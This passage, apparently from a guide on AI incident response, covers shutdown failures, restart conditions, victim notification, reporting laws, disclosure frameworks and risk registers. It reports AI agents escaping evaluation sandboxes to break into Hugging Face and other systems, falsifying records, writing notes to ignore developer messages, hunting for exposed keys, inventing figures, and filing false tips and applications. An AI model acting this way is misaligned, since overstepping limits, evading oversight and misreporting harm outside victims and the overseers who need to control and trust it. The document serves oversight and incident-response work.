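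Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). But METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Training an agent to recognise its limits will therefore not be enough if it is willing to cross them.

METR's outside investigation covered only a period set by OpenAI, which ended on 13 July, so it excluded the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure six days later. It also excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledges that, while drafting the report, it considered how the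 report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

It is unclear why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the evaluation could safely continue, or why the internal team's observation in May did not lead to a wider response. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes. METR does not know why many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so nobody can be sure how far the attack would otherwise have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether a developer's fixes address the root causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

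### When the stop fails

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, the live case mentioned earlier. Monitoring flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, but the automated stop then reportedly failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

Halving the detection time would have saved at most seven or eight minutes, while a working stop would have saved more than two hours. The failure came 25 days after OpenAI announced that it was developing tools to halt evaluations quickly across the company. It is unclear whether those tools were ready or covered training runs.

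A shutdown plan needs a second method that does not depend on the first. Suppose an automated stop and a network cutoff each fail one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 400. But if four-fifths of each method's failures come from a control system they share, both will fail about one time in 25. The second method could simply be a person with the authority and access to disconnect the network or switch off the machines.

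The agencies advise organisations to write shutdown policies for when controls fail and when monitors stop working or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. For example, a policy could require the person on call to cut a run's network access, without asking anyone first, if the run has not stopped five minutes after the shutdown order. Responders should also check the network logs to confirm that the agent has stopped, because a control panel may show it as stopped while the process is still running.

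Drills should stop real runs at unannounced times. Even after twenty successful drills, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%, so a team should also practise the backup method for stopping runs. At the refund shop, a drill takes a few minutes. Someone revokes the agent's payment credential in a quiet hour and checks that a test refund fails.

### Approving a restart

Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, staff rebuilt the package service, removed a shared credential, blocked the paths the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to the service's developer. These were sensible steps, but the agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July through a different flaw.

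Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed soon after the rebuild, but this is very little evidence that outside access was blocked. Even if the attempts are treated as a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 63%, and agents that search for new methods will do better than random attempts.

The model had also changed, because it had trained while agents could use the package service to send messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's review found that training had reinforced this kind of behaviour. Rebuilding a server does not remove what a model has learned, so the agencies include the model's weights among the things to restore from a verified copy. They also recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

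The table compares the main conditions in practice 7 with the July restart and with the terms OpenAI set after it stopped the research model.

| Agencies' condition | OpenAI's restart on 7 July | OpenAI's later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from verified copies | Rebuilt the package service, but kept using the model | Rebuilt the compromised infrastructure and locked away the model's copies |
| Fix or report the flaws | Blocked the known paths and told the developer | Reported further flaws and helped to test the patches |
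| Check that limits and monitors work | Agents escaped again within about a day | Network, monitoring and review requirements for each workload |
| Check that the new controls would have caught the incident | The later break-in went unnoticed for days | OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the early activity |
| Record who accepts the remaining risk | Leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication | Named decision rights, still in preparation in August |

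The later terms are much stricter. OpenAI decides on each workload separately, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations do not resume automatically. But "review guardrails" could mean a checklist, a week of testing, or something in between. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversee the work, and METR's investigation did not cover it.

Anthropic's return of Fable 5 in July is only a partial comparison, because it followed a government order rather than an agent's escape. But it had two features that OpenAI's terms lack: Anthropic published a measured success rate for the new safeguard, and a government body tested the safeguards before users got the model back. Outside testing is slower, but it means the people who want the restart are not the only ones judging whether it is safe.

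OpenAI also suspended training of its most advanced models after the September incident. It is unclear whether that pause has formally ended. On 29 October the company described how it now monitors its most advanced training runs, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both suggest that at least some work has resumed, although OpenAI could have trained much of Astra before the pause. An organisation that announces a pause should announce when the pause ends, which conditions the organisation met and who approved the restart.

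A smaller company can fit the same conditions on one page. After the weekend of false claims, the refund shop could replay all 2,000 claims against the repaired agent in a copy of its payment system. If the result meets the 2% limit, the shop could restart the agent with a $500 daily cap on refunds, and the owner would sign to accept the remaining risk. The shop could raise the cap after two weeks without an incident.

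### The organisations that agents break into

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the agencies' practices overlook the victims. The article is by the co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is over 80. About half reached an outside party. None of the organisations he lists was training or testing an agent at the time, but the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that do this work.

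His company could gain from this argument, and the figure of 80 is his own count. But his point about the audience is correct, as the agencies' text shows. His strongest practical point is that late notification can leave victims little or no time to save their logs. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which would have left six days to save the evidence. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted.

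He also objects that the agencies' list of what to monitor omits identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions a deployed agent uses. Victims and deployers can often see these when they cannot see the agent's reasoning. The list does omit identity, but other parts of the document partly address it. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies recommend limiting agents' access and revoking the credentials they used, and they refer to separate guidance on protecting identity tokens.

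His complaint about the definition of a control incident is weaker. The agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection, but such an attack is still an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so a victim can use NIST's general guide.

The agencies advise developers to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders, notify everyone whose systems an agent exploited, including those who were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. These steps depend on the developer noticing the incident and choosing to follow voluntary advice. The developer also revokes only credentials "under the organization's control", so victims have to revoke their own.

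Hugging Face responded without such help for the first few days. It detected the intruder, contained it and replaced stolen credentials before anyone told it that the intruder was an OpenAI model. A company that has never built an agent can prepare to do the same by keeping its access logs for at least six months, storing them where an intruder cannot change them, and publishing an address where an AI developer can reach its security team.

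## Telling affected parties, authorities and other developers

A published security address helps only if the developer writes to it soon enough. After an incident, an organisation may need to inform three groups. The people and organisations harmed need facts they can use to protect themselves. Authorities need to judge whether anyone else is in danger and whether anyone broke the law. Other developers need to know about flaws their own models may share.

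One announcement rarely serves affected parties, authorities and other developers alike. If a public post includes enough detail for another developer to reproduce a jailbreak, everyone else who reads it can learn the jailbreak too. Removing enough detail to make the post harmless would also remove what victims need to know, such as which account to close.

| | Affected parties | Authorities | Other developers |
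|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Anyone whose systems, data, money or health the incident touched | The bodies that the law names, and the police if lives are at risk | Developers whose models or software probably share the flaw |
| Timing | As soon as there is good reason to think they are affected | Within the legal deadline, even if the investigation is unfinished | Once somebody has reproduced the flaw, and before publication |
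| Contents | Times, addresses and accounts used, data reached, what to do now, whom to call | What happened, harm so far, the model involved, the response, date of the next report | Steps to reproduce, versions tested, success rate with counts, proposed publication date |
| What may stay out | Other victims' names, flaws still open elsewhere | Lawyers' advice, technical details that could wait for a patch | Users' data, the victim's identity |

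If time is short, the developer should tell the victims first, because only they can close their own accounts and save their own logs. They shouldn't have to wait while the developer's lawyers work out what to tell a regulator.

### The Medicare notice

OpenAI warned Australia too late and through the wrong channel. The agent that entered the country's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June reached public and non-public files. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, The Straits Times reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and how OpenAI gave notice, and told Sam Altman of his "extreme concern".

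The 84-day delay consists of 54 days before discovery and 30 days after it. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to shorten the first period, but it could have shortened the second by giving notice sooner. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. OpenAI now promises to contact an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. It has set no deadline, however, and a cautious investigator can take a month to become confident.

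Lehane pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis while others want to know at once. A developer can satisfy both by sending a first notice immediately and the analysis in a second one later. The first could read, with invented details: "Our records suggest that an AI agent we were testing opened files on your portal on 18 June, between 02:10 and 02:45 UTC. The addresses and account it used are below. We don't yet know whether it copied anything. Please disable the account and keep your logs from 1 June. We will write again within three days."

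An early notice will sometimes be wrong, but a false alarm usually harms the recipient far less than a late warning does. The reason for pausing an agent on an uncertain alert is therefore also a reason to send a notice early. The sender should state in each notice how sure they are.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. Many websites list a security contact, and national cyber-response teams can pass on an urgent message. If nobody replies within a day, the developer should call.

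During testing in July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which came before detection. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would therefore have made little difference to them, but it could have shortened Australia's wait by several weeks.

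When OpenAI's review of old logs finds an incident, OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named publicly. If it declines, OpenAI publishes a general account. This is fair to a victim that is still repairing its systems, but an organisation that stays anonymous still has to tell any of its customers who may also have lost data.

### What the reporting laws require

Most incident-reporting rules written for AI cover only the most powerful models or the riskiest uses. The table summarises the main texts, with all deadlines in hours or calendar days.

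| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | August 2025 |
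| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The authority in the country where it happened | August 2026 in the original text, but the EU has moved the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | January 2026 |
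| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened | DIGIT, a new state office | January 2027 |

Other states are adding their own rules, including Illinois with SB 315, so a developer should have a lawyer check such a table against the current texts before the developer needs it.

The EU law counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list omits break-ins to computer systems, which the code of practice covers with its five-day deadline. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet Article 55.

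The code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved. The initial report can be short. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports should cover the chain of events, the harm, the response, the root cause and any related near misses that the developer noticed.

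California's definition is much narrower. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

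Both state laws identify frontier models largely by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), two researchers at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, object in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such thresholds cannot account for agents. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want duties along the whole supply chain, because the developer of a downloadable model cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Their criticism is sound for agents built on small models, though computing power is easier to measure than independence.

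The refund shop has no duty under any row in the table, because it neither trained the model nor uses it for a purpose the EU lists as high-risk. But ordinary laws still apply. If its agent had shown one customer another customer's address, the shop would normally have 72 hours under EU data-protection law to tell the data-protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anybody at risk.

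Time spent deciding whether an incident is reportable counts against the deadline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes staff triaging a possible incident, investigating it and then analysing whether the law requires a report. A team that finishes its investigation before deciding whether to report could easily miss a 72-hour deadline, so in practice someone needs to decide on the first day and revisit the decision as facts arrive.

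### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious incident of its kind that OpenAI had disclosed, but most of the rules did not clearly require anyone to report it.

| Rule | Application to the incident |
|---|---|
| Article 55 | Arguable, since nobody was hurt and a break-in is not on the list of serious harms |
| Code of practice | Probably applies, with a deadline of five days |
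| Article 73 | Does not apply, because the agents were not a high-risk system in the law's sense |
| SB 53 | Does not apply, according to Californian officials |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force |

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. The deadline would not have been earlier, even though staff had seen the agents misbehaving in May and June, because they did not know then that an outside company would be involved. The five days start when the developer knows of the incident, not when better monitoring would have revealed it. All such deadlines share the weakness that a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets longer to report.

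California's officials said the incident fell below their threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closer to applying, because some agents falsified their records during a test of hacking rather than honesty. But a report would still have required evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, and a cautious company and a cautious official could disagree about what counts.

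Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also proposed a change in August. It would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the setting in which the Hugging Face agents escaped. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, and outsiders benefit only if the developer must also report what it finds.

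### The White House demand

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up on 4 October, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

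The task force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of the demand named no way to check compliance and no penalty. Unlike SB 53, a task force's statement does not by itself create a legal duty backed by fines. A developer that ignored the demand would still risk its relations with the government, including contracts and early talks about releases, which may matter more to a large company than a $1 million fine.

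The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the War Department, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it wanted timely and comprehensive reports, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes mandatory reporting as still under consideration. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Until then, "immediately" has no agreed meaning, but a sensible reading is that a developer should telephone the affected agency on the day it has good evidence and send the written account later.

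### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Most agent misbehaviour falls below every legal threshold for reporting, so the developer decides what to publish. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. After the story came out, it promised criteria for such cases.

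OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. The table is based on Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

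| Track | Kind of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, usually involving a third party | No fixed time |

An employee who thinks OpenAI should publish a case can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. It may also delay publishing details for security or legal reasons, or to give someone time to fix a flaw.

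The deadlines are strictest for the cases where delay does the least harm. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the larger-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach, in which the third party was a foreign government, presumably would have too. OpenAI may well need months to publish a full account of a complex case, but the framework could still set a deadline for a two-paragraph initial notice. Public disclosure also can't replace a private warning, which a victim needs much sooner than six business days.

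OpenAI released six reports along with the framework. In one, an unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In another, a model looked for exposed login keys on a public code site and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In two cases, models uploaded files to public websites without permission. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication, so the new deadlines would be a large improvement if OpenAI meets them.

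The reports describe individual cases, and OpenAI warns against using them to estimate how often its models misbehave. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, points out that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose incidents.

OpenAI justified the framework by saying that no clear standard for reporting misalignment exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replies that OpenAI has signed one, the EU code. Both have a point. The code covers incidents with serious consequences, which a model that invents a county's earnings figures would rarely cause. But it covered cybersecurity breaches well before OpenAI wrote its own rules. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months late, according to The Indian Express'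 *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### One flaw, several developers

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details after an agreed time, often 90 days in ordinary software. The delay protects users while the owner prepares a fix, and the publication date puts pressure on them to finish it.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. When a security engineer finds a flaw, a second engineer reviews the disclosure, and a programme manager handles correspondence and keeps records. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own procedure, prefers private channels such as a security email address, and avoids public bug trackers by default.

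These steps work well for a flaw with one owner. A jailbreak that works on five developers' models has five, and they will not finish together. Suppose each has an 80% chance of a working fix within 30 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five are ready is then

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

If each of five developers independently has a 98% chance of finishing a fix within 90 days, the chance that all five are ready by then is about 90%. Delaying publication for longer therefore helps more when several developers have to act, but it also gives attackers more time to find the same flaw.

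Every additional recipient might leak the details. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with 30. The finder should therefore first test a few harmless examples on each model, if its terms allow, and send the full details only to developers whose models are affected. Other developers can get a general warning without the working input.

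For a flaw shared by several models, a reasonable procedure would be as follows.

1. The finder names one coordinator, who keeps the list of recipients and the dates.
2. The coordinator contacts all affected developers on the same day, so that no company gets a head start over its rivals.
3. Each developer confirms the flaw, says how long it needs and repairs its model as soon as it can, without announcing what it changed.
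4. The group agrees on a publication date. It brings the date forward if somebody starts to exploit the flaw, and one slow developer cannot postpone it indefinitely.
5. On that date everyone publishes the kind of flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The working input stays private if it would still cause serious harm.

Independent coordinators, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, already do this for conventional software flaws that affect many vendors. AI makes the last two steps harder. The developers have to agree on a measured success rate that counts as "fixed", because a reworded jailbreak may still work after the repair. And if one of the models is available for download, the coordinator should give businesses that run old copies a filter or another defence they can install themselves.

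### The Frontier Model Forum

Large developers also share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, which the forum describes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part.

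The agreement lets members share three kinds of information: flaws, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data; threats, meaning attempts to access a model without permission or manipulate it; and "capabilities of concern", including abilities related to mass-casualty weapons, hacking and acting without supervision. Recipients may use this information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, so a member may not use what it learns about a rival's model to build a better product. These limits, together with legal checks to avoid breaking competition law, make companies more willing to share.

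The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or counts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. So it is hard to tell whether the members share their most embarrassing flaws or mainly information about outside attackers, which is less damaging for them to reveal.

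The events of 2026 are a good argument for fast sharing. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A private warning in May or June, when OpenAI's staff first noticed forbidden internet access, might have prompted developers to look weeks earlier. Whether the agreement called for such a warning is debatable, since the staff did not yet see the activity as serious.

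Another limit is that developers outside the Frontier Model Forum get no warning through it, and neither do small companies that build products on its members' models. The Forum plans to admit other developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. In slides presented to a NIST workshop in May 2026, it said that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

### How much more should developers have to report?

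GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably reveal incidents, since the public learned of the recent ones from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers. It recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would be investigated independently. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and share lessons, and the authorities would check that the repairs were made. GovAI also wants better ways to tell whose agent is responsible for an action. A pilot scheme would give developers some legal protection (a "safe harbour") if they report early and candidly.

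The case for covering internal use is the strongest. An agent that breaks into a company during a test does the same damage as one that a customer controls, and the victim cannot tell the difference. OpenAI accepts the principle in its request to California. The main drawback is more work for developers' legal teams, which seems small beside the risk to companies that never agreed to take part in the test.

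Reporting rules for near misses are harder to set. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that authorities would overlook the important ones, and it prefers voluntary sharing for close calls. Its members would have to comply with any wider duty, so they have an interest in this view, but the likely number of reports supports part of it. If serious flags occurred at the rate Astra received them in OpenAI's office simulation, a developer running ten million tasks a day would have about 6,300 flags to report each day.

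A law could avoid this by requiring individual reports only for near misses in which an agent got past a boundary meant to protect outsiders, such as a network cutoff. Developers could report the rest as quarterly totals of both tasks and flags. These totals would show whether the rate of flags was rising, which six selected cases cannot show. OpenAI's discovery of forbidden internet access on 26 May would have required an individual report, almost seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

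The Forum also objects to short deadlines, because an organisation that must report before it understands the cause will report unreliable conclusions. This is a good reason not to require a root-cause analysis within 72 hours, but a poor reason to delay the first notice, which can list what the developer knows and does not know. The EU code already works this way, with a quick initial report and a final one much later.

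Reports can also help attackers if they describe flaws that nobody has repaired, so a government office holding hundreds of such reports would be an attractive target for spies. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and attackers cannot obtain them by request, but the reports could still be stolen. To reduce this risk, the developer can name the affected system in the initial report but leave out the steps an attacker would need, and share those in person or after the repair.

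Legal liability is probably the main deterrent to candid reporting. Hoefer observes that a report explaining what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to people trying to prevent the next incident. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* studied nine other industries and found few reporting systems that serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. It suggests separate systems for each. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its regulators' powers to investigate and punish.

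A safe harbour is meant to reduce the conflict within a single system. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary version, it suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith.

The protection for incident reports has to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it promptly. American law on transport accidents offers a model, because it bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages but lets victims sue and prove their case from other records. A similar rule for AI could keep the developer's report out of court while leaving the logs, the contracts and the harm itself open to examination. The protection should lapse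 if the developer reports late, leaves out facts it knew or deletes the logs. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have been sued over the break-in by Hugging Face, which had its own record of 17,000 events to use as evidence.

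## Acting on risks that have not yet caused an incident

Near misses and worrying test results also help an organisation plan against harm that has not yet happened. This work is easy to postpone because no victim is waiting for an answer and there is usually no legal deadline. The organisation has to decide in advance which signals it will watch and what it must do in response to each one.

### Signals worth watching

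A test score that rises from one model version to the next is the easiest signal to interpret. In the UK institute's simulation of supply-chain attacks, the rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. That rise is reason enough to prepare for the next model, even though the attacks were simulated. Scores are comparable only if testers keep the tasks, tools and budget the same.

Clusters of near misses are harder to judge because some arise by chance. Suppose the refund shop normally records two near misses of a certain kind each month, and then records six. If near misses occur independently, six or more would occur in about 1.7% of months. But a shop that tracks 30 such kinds has a 39% chance of seeing at least one such cluster in any month. And if the agent handled twice as many claims as usual, four near misses would be normal, and six or more would occur in about one month in five.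 The shop should therefore check how many claims the agent handled, and then read the six cases for a common cause.

Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. It also cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A team that looks for clusters only in its monitors' alerts will miss many of them.

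New uses of a model can create a risk even when the model itself hasn't changed. In October 2026 JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and other large US banks detected unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts and began restricting them, according to an entry in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The refund shop should therefore find out how many of its own claims come from agents.

Outside research may reveal a danger that no developer could see in its own logs. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and adapt its strategy as it spreads. They consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face incident. Account bans and filters on hosted models would not stop such a worm, so companies that run networks have to prepare for it themselves.

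### What public incident records show

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, sorts the news reports in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes are rising as a share of coverage, some come and go, and others are declining. A theme's share can fall even as the number of reports on it rises. If privacy stories went from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, for example, their share would drop from 10% to 5%.

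According to the monitor's front page, AI incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The fall is not evidence that AI has become safer, because the share can drop when journalists write more about other AI topics.

In late October 2026 the OECD monitor held about 18,579 incidents and hazards of different kinds. They included a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses, classed as a hazard, and a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian data centres, classed as an AI incident. Flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, appeared on consecutive days, once as an incident and once as a hazard. By mid-November the monitor listed about 19,011 entries, an increase of roughly 20 a day, but this does not mean that AI was causing 20 new harms a day.

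Duplicates can also create an apparent trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm. They found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, which offers a rare chance to compare media reports with a mandatory record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news. The correlation between the two sets of monthly figures was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. The database had no incidents in more than half the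 months, though California recorded at least one collision in every month.

Trends by type of harm need the same caution. Reports of malicious use in the AI Incident Database have risen eightfold since 2022, according to TIME. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that deepfake scams feature heavily in its trends because the press covers them heavily.

A count of reports combines three quantities:

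reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the first two. They estimate that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these. For 2025, the estimates are about 12 million and 4 million. Harmful conversations rose by about 70%, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's data about its own models to every chatbot. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, use rose and harm per use fell in 59% of their simulated outcomes, both rose in 10%, and the rest were unclear.

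They match each combination of trends to a response.

| Use | Harm per use | Their name for it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising or flat | Rising | Escalating | Investigate causes urgently and consider new rules |
| Rising | Falling or flat | Mitigating | Keep the safeguards and watch closely |
| Falling | Rising or flat | Concentrating | Protect the people still affected |
| Falling or flat | Falling | Receding | Continue as before |

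The labels don't reflect scale. A problem that grew by 1.6 million conversations in a year is labelled "Mitigating", which sounds reassuring, so anyone using the table should put the totals beside it.

Public records are most useful for showing what kinds of harm are possible. One well-documented case at another shop is enough reason for the refund shop to add that risk to its list.

### From a signal to a register entry

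A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong, with a person responsible for each. If an entry reads only "AI fraud, high, monitor", nobody has to do anything. The invented entry below covers the refund shop's emerging risk. The shop has repaired its agent, and its staff now test popular shopping agents on a copy of the claims system. A person needs about 60 minutes to prepare a false claim convincing enough to pass the shop's checks.

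| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | One shopper uses an agent to file 5,000 false claims in a night |
| Signals | Banks find agents in customers' accounts; one group of linked accounts filed 31 claims in a day |
| Possible loss | $8,000 if the shop's agent pays 2% of them, $120,000 if it pays 30% as the first version did; rated high |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Indicator | Longest claim task, in minutes of human work, that any of three popular shopping agents completes in 80% of 40 tries |
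| Present level | 15 minutes in November, up from 7.5 in July |
| Level to start building | 10 minutes |
| Level to act | 60 minutes, or 100 claims in a day from linked accounts |
| Safeguard to build | A delivery code that the customer gives the courier; ten months, because the courier must change its system |
| Prepared response | Restore the $500 daily cap on refunds and send all other claims to a clerk |
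| Cost of a false alarm | About 15 hours of clerks' time a day, and honest customers who wait longer |
| Next review | 1 February, or sooner if a new shopping agent comes out |

The second condition for acting matters because the problem could start before the first is met. Shoppers might file thousands of simple claims long before any agent can manage a difficult one, and only the shop's own traffic would show it.

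Stock exchanges have used fixed triggers for years, halting trading automatically when prices move too far. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, recommends similar "circuit breakers" for AI. It also warns that many organisations have never tested their response plans. The head of payments should therefore switch on the cap for an hour during a quiet period to see whether the clerks can cope.

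### How much time is left

The level at which to start building depends on how fast the indicator is rising. If it doubles every *D* months, the time left before it reaches the trigger level is

time left = *D* × log₂(trigger level / present level)

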